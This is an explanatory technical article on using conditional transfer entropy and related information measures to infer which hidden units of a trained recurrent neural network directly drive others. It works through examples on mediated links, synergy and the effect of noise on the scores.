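# Conditional transfer entropy as a way to find which hidden units of a recurrent network directly drive others

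## Hidden units, direct links and transfer entropy

Transfer entropy measures, in bits, how much the recent past of one time series helps to predict the next value of another, beyond what the second series' own past provides. Thomas Schreiber introduced it in *Measuring Information Transfer* (2000), and neuroscientists have since used it to infer from recorded activity which neurons or brain regions influence others. The same calculation applies to an artificial recurrent neural network, a program whose internal state at each step depends on its state at the step before. One records the network's internal components while it runs and uses transfer entropy to infer which of them drive others. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this among the uses of transfer entropy in AI. However, one component can help to predict another without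 acting on it directly, for instance when the influence passes through a third. The usual remedy is conditional transfer entropy, which also accounts for the past of other components.

### The recurrent network and its links

In its plainest form the network computes

h(t+1) = tanh(W h(t) + U x(t+1) + b).

Here h(t) is a list of n numbers, the activations of the n hidden units at time step t, and x(t+1) is the input that arrives at the next step. W is an n-by-n table of recurrent weights, U a table of weights from the inputs to the hidden units, and b a list of constants, one per unit. The function tanh acts on each entry separately and squeezes it into the range between −1 and 1. Training sets W, U and b. After that they stay fixed and the network only runs. For a single unit j the update reads

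h_j(t+1) = tanh( Σ_i W_ji h_i(t) + Σ_k U_jk x_k(t+1) + b_j ),

so W_ji is the weight from unit i to unit j.

The units are "hidden" only in that their activations belong to neither the input nor the output. In *Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs*, Anselmi (2026) trained networks with this update to add two binary numbers one column at a time. When adding 9 and 5, the first pair of bits is 1 and 1, so the correct output is 0 and a 1 carries over to the next column. The carry appears in neither the input nor the output, so the hidden state has to hold it. Two hidden units are enough for the task.

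Unit i drives unit j directly if changing h_i(t), with everything else held fixed, changes h_j(t+1). In this update, a change of size δ in h_i(t) shifts the sum inside the tanh by W_ji δ. Because tanh is strictly increasing, h_j(t+1) changes exactly when W_ji is not zero, so the direct links are the nonzero entries of W.

If the only weights between three units A, B and C run from A to B and from B to C, a change in A at step t reaches B at t+1 and C at t+2. A's influence on C is mediated by B, because W has no entry for a direct link from A to C. If the weights instead run from A to B and from A to C, A is a common driver of B and C, which will tend to rise and fall together even though changing either has no effect on the other. An input that feeds more than one unit can also be a common driver, and inputs to a trained network nearly always do feed more than one.

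Correlations alone do not tell these cases apart. Kass, Bong and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of interacting neural populations*, point out that the same pattern of correlation can fit both a third variable driving two others and those two together producing the third. For a wide class of recurrent models, Wakhloo and Mizera (2026), in *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks*, derived equations that split neural correlations into contributions from paths of one synapse, two synapses and more. They could isolate the one-synapse contribution from correlations at high frequencies. This is encouraging, but their networks are in a stationary, asynchronous state, which may not hold for a network trained on a task.

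### Entropy, mutual information and transfer entropy

The entropy of a variable X is the average number of bits needed to encode its value:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits. The conditional entropy H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y. Mutual information is the difference that knowing Y makes, and conditional mutual information is the same difference for someone who already knows Z:

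I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

I(X; Y | Z) = H(X | Z) − H(X | Y, Z).

Lizier, Prokopenko and Zomaya (2008) explain in *A framework for the local information dynamics of distributed computation* that conditioning on Z can lower or raise the transfer entropy from Y to X. The transfer entropy falls when Y and Z carry the same information about X, and rises when X depends on the two in combination, which is called synergy.

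Mutual information is symmetric, so it doesn't show the direction of influence. Comparing the source now with the target one step later adds a direction, but Schreiber found that this lagged mutual information can give both false positives and false negatives. He simulated chains of sites in which each site feeds only the next. At one coupling strength, the sites settled into a regular alternation, and the lagged mutual information was 1 bit although no site was passing anything new to its neighbour. In a different chain, recorded as zeros and ones, the lagged mutual information was zero although the upstream site did influence the downstream one.

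His answer was to condition on the target's own past. For hidden units, with one step of history each, the transfer entropy from i to j is

T(i→j) = I( h_j(t+1); h_i(t) | h_j(t) ) = H( h_j(t+1) | h_j(t) ) − H( h_j(t+1) | h_j(t), h_i(t) ).

The general definition allows k past values of the target and l of the source. In the update above, only the source's present value acts on the target, so l = 1 is the natural choice for finding direct links. Choosing k is harder because a unit's older values can return to it through other units. Lizier and colleagues argue for a target history as long as possible, since otherwise the returning information is counted as transfer from the source.

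For example, suppose unit A takes the value 0 or 1 at each step by a fair coin toss, and unit B copies A's previous value correctly nine times in ten. B's past doesn't help predict its next value, so the entropy of B given its own past is 1 bit. Once A's previous value is also known, the only uncertainty left is whether B copied it correctly, which is 0.47 bits. Hence T(A→B) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, while T(B→A) is zero because nothing predicts the coin toss.

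If a unit C copies B with the same error rate, C agrees with the value A had two steps earlier 82% of the time. With a source history of two steps, T(A→C) is then 0.32 bits, even though there is no direct link between A and C. A common driver can also produce false links. Suppose B and C both copy A, and A repeats its last value 90% of the time. B and C are then noisy readings of the same slow signal, so each improves the forecast of the other, and with one step of history the transfer entropy is 0.05 bits in both directions. That is small, but it would be statistically significant in a long enough recording. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) derives such false links for whole branching networks.

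Even where the link is real, a positive value can be hard to attribute to the source. Suppose a target's next value is 1 exactly when its present value and the source's differ, and the source is a fair coin. The transfer entropy is 1 bit, yet neither the source's past nor the target's past alone gives any information about the target's next value. *Information Flows?* (2015) uses an example with these values to question whether one bit is really "transferred" at each step. The bit is synergy between source and target, but the formula attributes all of it to the source.

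### Granger causality

Economists had an older measure built on the same comparison. Granger causality fits two linear regressions to the target, one on its own past and one on its own past together with the source's, and compares the variance of the errors:

F(i→j) = ln( error variance without the source / error variance with it ).

Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, proved that F is exactly twice the transfer entropy for jointly Gaussian variables, provided both use natural logarithms. The entropy of a Gaussian variable is half the logarithm of its variance plus a constant, so the transfer entropy, which is a difference of two conditional entropies, is half the logarithm of a ratio of error variances. A source that halves the error variance has F = ln 2, or about 0.69, and a transfer entropy of half a bit.

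Tanh activations are bounded and often pile up near −1 and 1, so they are not Gaussian, and the equivalence between Granger causality and transfer entropy is at best approximate. Outside the Gaussian case, a nonzero Granger causality still implies a nonzero transfer entropy, but transfer entropy can be nonzero when Granger causality is zero. In the example of the differing values, linear regression finds no influence even though the transfer entropy is one bit.

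Both measures are about prediction. Barnett and colleagues state that only perturbing a system can unambiguously identify its physical causal structure, and *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) argues that predictive transfer and causal effect are distinct concepts which researchers have too often equated. Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava (2026), in *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy*, compared the two in a linear system of two variables in which y acts on x. They defined the causal response as the squared weight times the variance of y, divided by the variance of the noise in x. The Granger measure, taken as the relative increase in error variance when y is left out, equals that response multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between x and y. At a correlation of 0.8 the measure is 64% below the response,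 and as the correlation approaches 1 it falls to zero even though the weight is unchanged. In resting-state brain scans of ten people, the measure was 39.4% below the response. Correlation between hidden units would lower the measure in the same way, so a low score is weak evidence that a link is missing.

### Where the variation comes from

A unit that never moves has zero entropy, and no source can improve the prediction of it. Everything above therefore depends on something making the activations vary. Written out in full, a recorded network has three such sources:

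h(t+1) = tanh( W h(t) + U x(t+1) + b + ξ(t) )

y(t) = h(t) + ε(t).

The changing input is x. The term ξ is process noise, which enters the update and carries forward through the dynamics. The term ε is measurement noise, which affects only the recorded value y.

Brain recordings contain all three. *Improved inference of latent neural states from calcium imaging data* explains that calcium imaging, for instance, measures spiking only indirectly, through a fluorescent signal that rises with the calcium in a cell after it fires. The model in *Inferring Neuronal Dynamics from Calcium Imaging Data* therefore has an input, a noise term in the equation for the neuron's state and another in the equation for the fluorescence. For electrode recordings, *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* similarly attributes part of the observed noise to the experiment, such as electrodes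 that shift over time, and part to the animal, such as its level of arousal.

Measurement noise is especially harmful because it can reverse the estimated direction of influence. Nalatore, Rangarajan and Ding (2007), in *Mitigating the effects of measurement noise on Granger causality*, simulated a pair of series in which Y drives X and X has no effect on Y. They then added measurement noise to both series, and the noise on Y had a standard deviation 2.5 times that of Y's process noise. X now appeared to drive Y, and Y no longer appeared to drive X. They show algebraically that, in this system, noise on the driver alone creates the false link, while noise on either series can mask the true one.

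A trained network run with fixed weights avoids this problem because the recorded activation is the same number that enters the next update. The plain update also has no process noise, so activity depends only on the input and the starting state. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (Torre, Viscione and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the input matters in networks trained to produce random-looking sequences from a stream of Gaussian random numbers. Without the stream, activity settled to a single fixed point from every starting state tested, whereas with it, activity kept circling along closed orbits.

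The randomness in those networks is an input, so anyone who records it can reproduce every step exactly. If it isn't recorded, it acts as process noise shared by many units, because U feeds it to all of them at once. Some trained networks have noise inside the update. *Quantifying the cost of network computations to unpack structure-function relationships* (2026), for example, uses networks of 64 tanh units with Gaussian noise added to each unit's summed input. Most trained networks have no such noise, so their update is deterministic, which changes what transfer entropy can detect.

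### Why infer links when the weights are there to read

Inferring direct links from activations can be useful even for a plain recurrent network, where W already lists them all. Unless training forces weights to zero, nearly every entry of W is nonzero, so nearly every unit links directly to every other, and the list is often of little use. The weights don't show which links matter on the inputs the network actually receives. For example, a source unit that swings between 0 and 1 might connect to a target with a weight of 0.5. If the rest of the target's input sums to zero, the swing moves the target from 0 to 0.46. If the rest sums to 3, it moves the target only from 0.995 to 0.998. If the source stays at one value throughout, the link carries no information, even if its weight is large. The Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each unit's next value with respect to each unit's present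 value, measures how sensitive the target is to the source but not whether the source ever varies.

Neuroscientists make the same distinction between which connections exist and how they are used. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) treats anatomical connections as potential relationships and uses activity to estimate the expressed ones separately. *Functional connectomes of neural networks* (2024) applies this approach to trained artificial networks, whose weights are all available, and computes the correlation between the outputs of every pair of neurons. Correlation has no direction and does not separate direct from mediated influence, so a directed, conditional measure would be an improvement.

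Other architectures have no single weight to read for a pair of units. In a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, three gates control what the state keeps, admits and releases. Each gate, and the candidate for new content, is its own function of the previous state, as the equations in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) show. One unit therefore acts on another through four weights, and because the gates multiply what passes through them, the effect of each weight depends on the others and changes between time steps. In a stacked network, each layer has its own recurrent matrix and its own matrix of weights from the layer below, as *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) defines them. The previous activation of a first-layer unit reaches a second-layer unit through every first-layer unit it feeds, so its influence is a sum over all those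 routes.

A plain recurrent network can also be used to test the inference method, because its weights show the true wiring. In a brain the wiring is mostly unknown, so a map inferred from activity is hard to check. For this reason, Novelli, Wollstadt and colleagues (2019), in *Large-scale directed network inference with multivariate transfer entropy and hierarchical statistical testing*, tested their method on simulated networks. They caution that an inferred network need not match the physical one in general, since the inferred network changes with the activity. The two should match given enough data, provided that every relevant node is recorded and the statistics of the activity stay constant, among other conditions. A trained recurrent network can fully meet the recording condition, because every unit and every input can be recorded. Its wiring also comes from learning a task instead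 of from a random generator.

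## How conditioning on other units removes mediated links in theory

Transfer entropy already treats the target's own past as known. To remove a mediated link, one treats the past of the mediating unit as known too. For a source i, a target j and a set K of other units, the conditional transfer entropy is

T(i→j | K) = I( h_j(t+1); h_i(t) | h_j(t), h_K(t) ).

Conditional transfer entropy is the number of bits that i's present value adds to a forecast of j already based on the present values of j and every unit in K. If i affects j only through units in K, its present value adds no information, so the result is zero. *Towards a Synergy-based Approach to Measuring Information Modification* (2013) calls the version without K "apparent" transfer entropy to distinguish the two.

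Sun and Bollt (2015), in *Causation Entropy Identifies Indirect Influences, Dominance of Neighbors and Anticipatory Couplings*, defined a slightly more general quantity, causation entropy:

C(Q→j | K) = H( h_j(t+1) | h_K(t) ) − H( h_j(t+1) | h_K(t), h_Q(t) ).

The source Q can include several units, and causation entropy conditions on the target's own past only if K contains j. When Q is a single unit and K contains j, causation entropy equals conditional transfer entropy. When K is empty, causation entropy is the lagged mutual information between Q and j.

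Conditioning on the target's past is optional, which suits hidden units. In the plain update, a unit's previous value affects its next one only through W_jj, one weight among n, so it may be a poor predictor of the next value. Sun and Bollt simulated a similar case using chaotic maps in which X and Y drive each other strongly, both drive Z, and Z drives neither. The transfer entropy from Z to X was still positive. X's next value depended mostly on Y's present value, which depended mostly on X's value one step earlier. X's present value therefore predicted its next value poorly, while Z still carried some information about the earlier X. Once Y's present value was also known, Z added almost no information about X's next value. So without conditioning on other units, transfer entropy can make a unit appear to drive one of its own drivers.

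### A chain of three units

A linear chain shows the effect of conditioning in numbers. Let X be white noise with variance 1, meaning that each value is a fresh Gaussian draw unrelated to the ones before, and let

Y(t+1) = 0.8 X(t) + 0.6 η(t+1)

Z(t+1) = 0.8 Y(t) + 0.6 ζ(t+1),

where η and ζ are independent white noise, also with variance 1. Since 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, Y and Z have variance 1 as well. None of the three series helps to predict itself, so the transfer entropy at a given lag is just the mutual information at that lag. For two Gaussian variables with correlation r, this is −½ log₂(1 − r²).

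Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z(t+2) = 0.64 X(t) plus noise. The correlation between X and Z at lag two is 0.64, and X gives 0.38 bits about Z. Once Y(t+1) is known, however, the only uncertainty left in Z(t+2) is the new noise ζ, which is independent of X, so X adds 0 bits. The direct link from Y to Z has a correlation of 0.8 and gives 0.74 bits.

At lag one, the false link from X to Z does not appear even without conditioning, because Z(t+1) depends on X(t−1), and X(t) carries no information about X(t−1). *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* derives the same result for linear chains of any length, where only neighbours have positive transfer entropy at lag one. A recurrent network updates in exactly one step, so a lag of one might seem to make conditioning unnecessary.

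That hope fails if the source is correlated over time. Suppose X keeps 0.9 of its previous value at each step and adds enough noise to hold its variance at 1. X(t) then predicts X(t−1) well, and the transfer entropy from X to Z at lag one is 0.19 bits. Conditioning on Y(t) reduces it to zero. Hidden units that hold a memory change slowly, so this is likely to be the usual case in a trained network.

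A false link also appears if the recording is slower than the dynamics. If one stores only every second step of the original chain, X gives 0.38 bits about the next recorded value of Z. Conditioning on Y no longer removes this link, because the mediating value, Y(t+1), was not recorded. The real links also disappear, since X(t) does not affect Y(t+2) and Y(t) does not affect Z(t+2). The inferred map then contains only the false link from X to Z. With a trained network, this is easy to avoid by storing every step.

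Even when the links are correct, their scores are a poor guide to their weights. In a linear chain where every weight is 1 and every unit receives noise of variance 1, the formula in *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* gives 0.5 bits for the first link, 0.79 for the second and 1.73 for the tenth. Noise accumulates down the chain, so later units vary more and transmit more information.

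### The theorem and its assumptions

In the chain it was obvious which unit to condition on. In a larger network it isn't, because knowing which units mediate an influence would require the very map one is trying to infer. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* proves that causation entropy can nonetheless identify a node's direct parents, meaning the nodes with a direct link to it. The model is

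h_j(t+1) = f_j( A_j1 h_1(t), …, A_jn h_n(t), ξ_j(t+1) ),

where the parents of j are the nodes i for which A_ji is not zero. The last argument, ξ_j, is process noise, which most trained networks do not have. The theorem assumes that the process is stationary, with a continuous probability distribution, and that it meets three further conditions.

1. Given the whole state at one step, earlier states add nothing to the prediction of the next, and the rule of prediction is the same at every step.
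2. Given the present values of j's parents, no other node adds anything to the prediction of j.
3. If two sets of nodes contain different parents of j, then knowing one set gives a different prediction of j from knowing the other. This is the faithfulness assumption.

A recurrent network meets the first two conditions if its inputs are independent across time steps. If the inputs are correlated over time, past activations help predict the next input, and through it the next state, so the analysis has to include the input among the known variables. Stationarity is harder to satisfy when the network runs in trials with a beginning and an end.

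The third condition, the most demanding, requires every parent to have a visible effect no matter which other parents are already known. A network without noise can violate it because one unit's activation may be an exact function of the others'. In *Identifying Coupling Structure in Complex Systems through the Optimal Causation Entropy Principle*, Sun, Cafaro and Bollt (2014) encountered an extreme case in a model of the repressilator, a synthetic biological system. At equilibrium the system generated no information from which to infer links, so they first applied small random perturbations.

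If K contains all the parents of j, the second condition implies that no other node can add information about j's next value. If K lacks a parent, the third condition implies that adding that parent changes the prediction, so its causation entropy is positive. The sets that give the most information about j's next value are therefore exactly those that contain every parent, and the smallest of these is the set of parents itself.

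The theorem also implies that node i is a parent of j exactly when the causation entropy from i to j, conditioned on all the other nodes, is positive. This test may be less useful for a trained network than it seems. Nearly every entry of W is usually nonzero, so a perfect application of the theorem would return nearly all possible links. A useful map would have to rank the links by size, but the theorem concerns only whether a score is zero.

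### Adding parents one at a time

Conditioning on every other unit at once gives the right answer in theory, but it requires estimating a probability distribution over the entire network. For 64 hidden units, the distribution covers the present value of each unit and the next value of the target, which makes 65 variables. Even if each variable is recorded only as high or low, there are about 4 × 10¹⁹ combinations, and no recording could contain more than a tiny fraction of them. Shahsavari Baboukani, Graversen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Estimating Conditional Transfer Entropy in Time Series* that conditioning on all other variables is preferable in principle, but each added variable makes the estimate less accurate.

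Greedy selection avoids most of this by keeping the conditioning set small. For each target, it starts with an empty set K and proceeds as follows.

1. Compute the causation entropy from every candidate to the target, given K.
2. Add the candidate with the highest value to K, and repeat until no remaining candidate adds anything.
3. Go back through K and remove each unit that adds nothing once the rest of K is known.

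Sun and Bollt proposed only the forward search. Pruning, the third step, is necessary because a unit that looked informative early on may turn out to be redundant. For example, let a target D receive A + B plus noise, where A, B and the noise are independent and each has variance 1. A fourth unit, M, receives the same signals as A and B, so its value is their sum with an error of variance 1. M has no link to D. On the first pass, M gives 0.42 bits about D, while A and B give 0.29 each, so the search selects M. Next it adds A, which contributes 0.08 bits given M, and then B, which contributes 0.29 given both. M then adds no information, because A and B determine everything about D except the noise, so pruning removes M.

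The search always ends at the true parents when the theorem's assumptions hold and the values are exact, but it can go wrong when the values are estimated. If M's error has a variance of only 0.2, M gives 0.67 bits and A then adds 0.009. In a short recording, that gain could easily be mistaken for zero, and the search would stop with M as D's only parent, giving one false link and two missing ones. Conditioning on everything else at once would assign 0.11 bits each to A and B and none to M. Novelli and colleagues describe greedy solutions as only locally optimal. Guaranteeing the best set would require testing every subset of candidates, and the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of candidates.

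Later versions keep this scheme but change the details. Novelli and colleagues select from the target's own past before they consider any sources, so they credit a source only with information that the target's history doesn't already provide. They finish by testing all the selected sources together. Shahsavari Baboukani and colleagues stop the search when a new variable no longer improves a nonlinear forecast of the target by a set margin. *CausationEntropy* (Slote, Fish and Bollt, 2026) presents a Python package that lets the user choose separate significance thresholds for the forward and backward passes. *Fractal Conditional Correlation Dimension Infers Complex Causal Networks* (Canlı Usta and Bollt, 2024) uses the same two stages with a geometric measure in place of entropy.

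All of these methods help most when each target has few parents. If a target has five parents, the search rarely needs to condition on many more than five units, but if it has 64, the conditioning set grows to the whole network and the search has no advantage over full conditioning. Stopping the search early in a densely connected network gives a short list of units that together predict the target well, which may be useful, but it is not the set of direct links.

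### When two sources matter only together

Suppose A and B are independent fair coins and D(t+1) is 1 exactly when A(t) and B(t) differ (exclusive-or). Knowing only A or only B leaves even odds on D, so each pairwise transfer entropy to D is 0 bits. But if B is already known, learning A determines D, so the conditional transfer entropy from A is 1 bit. The same is true of B when A is known. The two conditional transfer entropies add up to 2 bits, although D has an entropy of only 1 bit.

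*Information Flows?*, by Ryan James, Nix Barnett and James Crutchfield, uses this example to criticise both measures. Transfer entropy fails to detect the influence. Conditional transfer entropy detects it but counts the same bit in full for A and again for B, although neither provides it alone. They trace the problem to the mistaken idea that conditioning on B simply subtracts B's contribution. They add that a network of pairwise links cannot represent a three-way relationship, and suggest hypergraphs, in which a single edge can join more than two nodes.

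The criticism is less serious when the goal is to find direct links. Changing A while holding B fixed changes D, so A drives D directly, and B also drives D directly. Conditional transfer entropy correctly identifies both links. The criticism concerns the size of the scores, which would matter in a densely connected network, where the links can be ranked only by size.

The effect also occurs with simple addition, not just exclusive-or. In an example from *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy*, the target is the sum of two fair coins. Each coin gives 0.5 bits about the sum by itself and 1 bit once the other is known. Since hidden units add up their inputs, many conditional scores in a recurrent network will include some of this joint information.

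Greedy selection has a more serious problem with exclusive-or. On the first pass both A and B score zero, so the search stops and reports that D has no parents. Conditioning on units already selected lets the search detect a joint effect, but only after it has selected one of the pair. The same failure can occur when the target's own past is one of the pair. In the earlier example, where the target depends on whether its own value and the source's differ, a search that accepts the target's past only if it is informative by itself would miss a link that ordinary transfer entropy detects.

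The theorem rules out such cases by assuming faithfulness. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* defends this assumption by arguing that the cancellation is rare and happens only when the probabilities are exactly one half. That is true, but the link is nearly as hard to detect when the probabilities are close to one half. If B is 1 with probability 0.6, A alone gives 0.03 bits about D, compared with 1 bit when B is known. With probability 0.51, A alone gives 0.0003 bits, which is too little to distinguish from zero without a very long recording. The operation may not be unusual, either. *Information-theoretic analyses of neural data to minimize the effect of researchers' assumptions* (2022) points out that a neuron that signals a binary prediction error, firing when its input and its prediction disagree, acts much like an exclusive-or.

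In the plain tanh network, though, a single update cannot hide all the parents in this way. Suppose the search for unit j's parents has stopped with some still missing, and let r be their combined contribution, the sum of W_ji h_i(t) over the missing units. If r still varies once K is known, its variance is

Var(r | K) = Σ W_ji Cov( h_i(t), r | K ),

and for this to be positive, at least one missing unit must covary with r. It then also covaries with the total input to j, assuming that the external input and any noise are either known or independent of the present activations. Because tanh is invertible, h_j(t+1) carries the same information as that total, so the missing unit has a positive score and the search would not have stopped. With exact values, it can stop early only if the units in K already determine what the missing ones contribute. The argument depends on the inputs being added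 together. The gates of an LSTM multiply, so it offers no such assurance there.

### Splitting the score into parts

If conditional scores mix different kinds of influence, the natural reply is to separate them. Williams and Beer (2011), in *Generalized Measures of Information Transfer*, do so with partial information decomposition, which splits the information that two sources A and B give about a target D into four parts:

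I(A, B; D) = R + U_A + U_B + S.

R is the redundant information, which either source provides. U_A and U_B are the information unique to A and to B, and S is the synergy, which requires both sources. A provides R + U_A by itself and U_A + S when B is known. Conditioning on B therefore removes mediated links by removing R, but it also adds S.

In the chain, the two sources are X at one step and Y at the next, and the target is Z a step later. X gives 0 bits about Z once Y is known, so if no part of the information can be negative, X has no unique information about Z and no synergy with Y. All of X's 0.38 bits are therefore redundant with Y, and the rest of Y's 0.74 bits are unique to Y. In the exclusive-or, the whole bit about the target is synergy between the two sources.

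The split can also change the interpretation of real data. Williams and Beer applied it to recordings of heart rate and breathing from a patient with sleep apnoea, treating the target's own past as the second source. The unique part was consistent with zero in both directions. The transfer entropy that earlier analyses had reported was thus all synergy, and the heart's effect on breathing depended on how full the chest was.

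In most cases, unlike the chain, the split depends on how redundancy is defined, because there are four unknown parts and only three equations, one for each source and one for the pair. Williams and Beer define redundancy as the smaller of the amounts of information that the two sources provide about each value of the target, averaged over those values. For the sum of two coins, this gives 0.5 bits of redundancy, no unique information and 1 bit of synergy, even though the coins are independent. A definition under which independent sources have no redundancy would give 0.5 bits unique to each coin and 0.5 bits of synergy. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) has an example in which one definition makes the entire transfer entropy unique and another makes it all synergy.

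There may be no definition of the parts that has every property one would want. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) prove in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* that the parts cannot have all three of these ordinary properties of information: being non-negative, staying the same when the values of the variables are relabelled, and obeying the chain rule. Under the chain rule, information about a pair of targets equals the information about the first plus the information about the second given the first.

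Decomposition becomes harder with more sources. Two sources have 4 parts, three have 18 and five have 7,579, with only 31 equations to determine them. Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026), in *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition*, cite an example in which the sources are two coins and their exclusive-or, and the target is all three together. Under commonly accepted axioms, three of the parts are 1 bit each, although the total information is only 2 bits. They also show that, with three or more sources, two systems can have identical parts but different total information, so no choice of axioms would repair the scheme in general. Even without these results, fully decomposing a hidden unit's inputs would be impractical because a unit usually has far more than three parents.

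James, Masante Ayala and colleagues (2018), in *Modes of Information Flow*, try a different approach, borrowed from cryptography. They count information as flowing from A to D only if the two could use it to agree on a secret key while an eavesdropper watches the rest of the system. The exact rate is hard to compute, so they use an upper bound, the intrinsic mutual information:

I(A; D ↓ B) = the minimum of I(A; D | B′) over all degraded versions B′ of B.

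Degrading B can mean leaving it unchanged or discarding it completely, so the result is never larger than either the conditional or the plain mutual information. A mediated link still scores zero, because conditioning on the unchanged B removes it. In the exclusive-or, A carries no information about D once B is discarded, so the score is again zero. The score is a reasonable measure of what A contributes by itself, but using it to test for direct links would be a mistake, because it would reject two real links.

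None of these measures can separate sources that always move together. If A drives D and B always has the same value as A, each gives 0 further bits about D once the other is known, so conditioning on everything would reject the true link along with the false one. A greedy search would keep one of the two by chance. Strong correlation causes a similar problem even when the sources aren't exact copies. If D(t+1) is 0.8 A(t) plus 0.6 times independent noise, A gives 0.74 bits by itself, but only 0.025 bits given a unit that correlates with it at 0.99. For exact copies, Williams and Beer conclude that observation alone cannot show whether A, B or both drive the target, and that one has to intervene to find out.

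## What transfer entropy becomes when the dynamics have no noise

In a trained network without process noise, the present state and the input fix every unit's next value exactly. If the activations are also continuous, transfer entropy conditioned on everything else is usually either zero or infinite. An infinite value shows that a direct link exists but not how strong it is, and zero does not rule out a link.

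### Why the value is zero or infinite

Take a source i and a target j, and let "the rest" stand for everything else that enters j's update: the present values of all units other than i, and the input x(t+1). The update is then

h_j(t+1) = tanh( W_ji h_i(t) + c ),

where c adds up the other contributions and depends only on the rest. Without a direct link, W_ji is zero, so the rest already fix h_j(t+1) and the source adds 0 bits. With a direct link, the answer depends on the source. If the rest also fix h_i(t), learning it adds nothing, and the value is again zero. If h_i(t) can still take a continuous range of values, so can the target, and the source's exact value then gives the target's to every decimal place. Each decimal place is worth log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, and there is no last one, so the total is infinite.

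*The problem of infinite information flow* (Bian and Bollt, 2025) proves this for any target that is a deterministic function of the source and the rest. The proof uses the fact that conditional mutual information is an average of ordinary mutual information over the possible values of the rest. When the rest is fixed at one value, all the pairs of source and target values lie on a curve. If source and target were independent, pairs would land on that curve with probability zero. Mutual information measures how far the actual pairs depart from independent ones, and it is infinite when the actual pairs fall where independent ones would fall with probability zero. The average is infinite if this happens for even a small fraction of the values of the rest. A source that varies freely at one step in a thousand therefore has the same infinite transfer entropy as one that does so at every step.

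Two rules for a target's next value illustrate the problem. One takes the fractional part of u + v, and the other takes the fractional part of 100(u + v). Someone who knows u and v to two decimal places can predict the target to nearly two places under the first rule but learns nothing about it under the second. The transfer entropy from u is infinite under both rules.

Surasinghe and Bollt (2020), in *On Geometry of Information Flow for Causal Inference*, reach the same result by adding noise to the target's next value and letting the noise shrink to zero. The transfer entropy tends to zero if the target depends only on its own past, and to infinity if it also depends on the source. They propose a geometric measure instead. If the target's next value is plotted against its present value, the points lie on a curve when the source has no effect and fill an area when it has one. The measure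 is the difference in dimension, which is 0 or 1 in their linear example. It avoids the infinity but still shows only whether the source has an effect, not how large the effect is.

With discrete states the value is normally finite. A deterministic update leaves no uncertainty about the target once the source and the rest are known, so the conditional transfer entropy is simply the uncertainty that remained before:

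T(i→j | rest) = H( h_j(t+1) | rest ).

Suppose the target is 1 when its summed input is above zero and 0 otherwise, the source is a fair coin worth 0 or 1, and the other contributions are spread evenly between −1 and 1. With a weight of 0.5, the source determines the outcome a quarter of the time, when the other contributions lie between −0.5 and 0. It provides 1 bit in those cases and none otherwise, so the score is 0.25 bits. With a weight of 0.1, the score is 0.05 bits, so here it reflects the strength of the link. If the target is a tanh unit with continuous values, though, the same coin gives 1 bit at any nonzero weight, because even a tiny shift in the target reveals the coin's value.

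A computer's activations are also discrete. A 32-bit number has at most 2³² values, so no score can exceed 32 bits. But a score near that limit would depend more on the number format than on the network.

The transfer entropy is also infinite only when we condition on all of the target's other parents. Let D(t+1) be the sum of A(t), B(t) and C(t), three independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. A alone gives 0.29 bits about D, because B and C act as noise. Conditioning on B raises this to 0.5 bits, and conditioning on both B and C makes it infinite. A greedy search would therefore assign 0.29 bits to the first parent it selects and an infinite amount to the last, even though all three have the same weight.

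A transfer entropy of zero can be just as misleading. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (Ay, 2020) describes two units, X and Y, that take the values −1 and 1. Each unit's next value is the opposite of Y's present value, with some chance of error, so Y drives X and X drives nothing. Ay's formulas give a one-step transfer entropy from Y to X of 0.33 bits at an error rate of 12% and 0.04 bits at 0.25%. Without errors it is zero, even though Y determines X completely, because the two units always have the same value and X's own past predicts X just as well.

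Ay's remedy is to condition only on the information in X's past that the update uses. Here the update does not depend on X's past, so there is nothing to condition on, and the score rises to 1 bit as the errors disappear. This is the right answer, but computing it requires knowing the update. For a trained network the update is known, and it already shows which links exist.

### How noise sets the scale

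Process noise in the target makes the score finite. Let v be the variance of the source given the rest, w the weight of the link and s the standard deviation of Gaussian noise in the target's summed input. If the source is Gaussian given the rest, the summed input has a variance of w²v + s² before one learns the source and s² afterwards. The conditional transfer entropy is therefore

T = ½ log₂( 1 + w²v / s² ).

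The tanh makes no difference because it is invertible. Sinha and Vaidya (2018), in *On Information Transfer in Control Dynamical Systems*, derive a matrix version for linear systems. They hold the source constant instead of conditioning on it, but both approaches give the same formula for one step in a two-part system.

The table shows the scores of three links in bits. In the first two links, the source's variance comes from the network's activity and does not depend on the noise. In the third, the other units determine the source except for its own process noise, so its remaining variance is s².

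| Link | s = 0.1 | s = 0.01 | s = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.5, v = 0.1 | 0.90 | 3.99 | 7.30 |
| w = 0.25, v = 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.99 | 6.30 |
| w = 1, v = s² | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The first link is the same in every column, but its score grows eightfold. Once the noise is small enough, each tenfold reduction adds 3.32 bits, the information in one more decimal digit. A score in bits therefore means little without the noise level. For example, a threshold of 1 bit would reject this link at s = 0.1 and accept it at s = 0.01.

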